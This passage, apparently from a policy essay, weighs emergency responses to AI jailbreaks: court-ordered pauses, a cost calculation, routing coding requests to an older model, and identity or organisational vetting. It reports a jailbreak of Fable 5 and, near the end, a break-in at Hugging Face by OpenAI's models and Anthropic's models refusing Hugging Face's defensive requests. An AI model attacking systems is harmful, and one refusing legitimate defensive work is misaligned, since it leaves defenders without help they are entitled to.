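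The two positions are closer than they seem, because a judge could suspend a model for a few days on limited evidence and require much more for a longer order. Workplace safety law, as thezvi notes, already lets the government get a similar temporary court order without first notifying the employer. But Cimino also said that the draft does not replace export controls, the power Lutnick used in June, so the court might not have been involved even if the draft had been law.

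A simple calculation supports a short pause. Suppose customers lose $5 million for every day a model is offline, a serious jailbreak does $50 million of damage a day, and experts need two days to find out whether a new jailbreak is serious. Pausing the model for those two days costs $10 million. Leaving it online costs $100 million if the jailbreak is serious and nothing if it is minor. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of a serious jailbreak is above 10%. If the experts then find that the jailbreak is minor, keeping the model offline for another 16 days would cost $80 million and prevent no damage.

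The figures are invented, and a serious attack could cost far more, which would justify a pause at a much lower probability.

### Restricting less than the whole model

Officials could also narrow an emergency measure, for example by disabling one capability. In June, Anthropic could have temporarily widened Fable 5's classifiers to send every request to read or repair code, the kind of task involved in Amazon's jailbreak, to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A program that drafted letters for a hospital would have kept working, but programmers and defenders would have lost the stronger model for much of their work. Attackers might also have found a way to disguise their requests.

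If nobody yet knew the extent of a jailbreak, it would be safer to answer every request with the older model. Attackers would gain nothing they didn't already have, customers' programs would mostly keep running, and the developer would not need to collect personal information. However, the quality of the answers could fall without warning, and a business that had tested its product only on the newer model might prefer an error message to an unreliable answer. Developers could let each customer choose in advance between the older model's answers and an error message.

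Checking users' identities would let some people keep the full model. It would also make attackers easier to trace and ban, although a criminal could use a stolen account. Users would lose a lot of privacy, particularly if a business had to collect identity documents from everyone who used its software. The checks would also shut out some legitimate users, such as volunteers who maintain open-source programs under pseudonyms. Nationality is an especially poor test of risk, since an American criminal could keep access under the June order while a Canadian nurse lost it.

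Vetting whole organisations, as officials did when they partly restored access to Mythos 5, is less intrusive than checking each employee's passport. But large, well-known organisations are more likely to be approved. A small security firm may protect many customers and still be unknown to the officials or developers who decide.

In July, while Hugging Face was responding to the break-in by OpenAI's models, it tried to use Anthropic's models, but they refused its requests. Forlini reports that the company said it had to use an open-source Chinese model instead. A company under attack has no time to apply for trusted access and wait for approval. Defenders would need to enrol before an emergency or have a way to get approval within hours.
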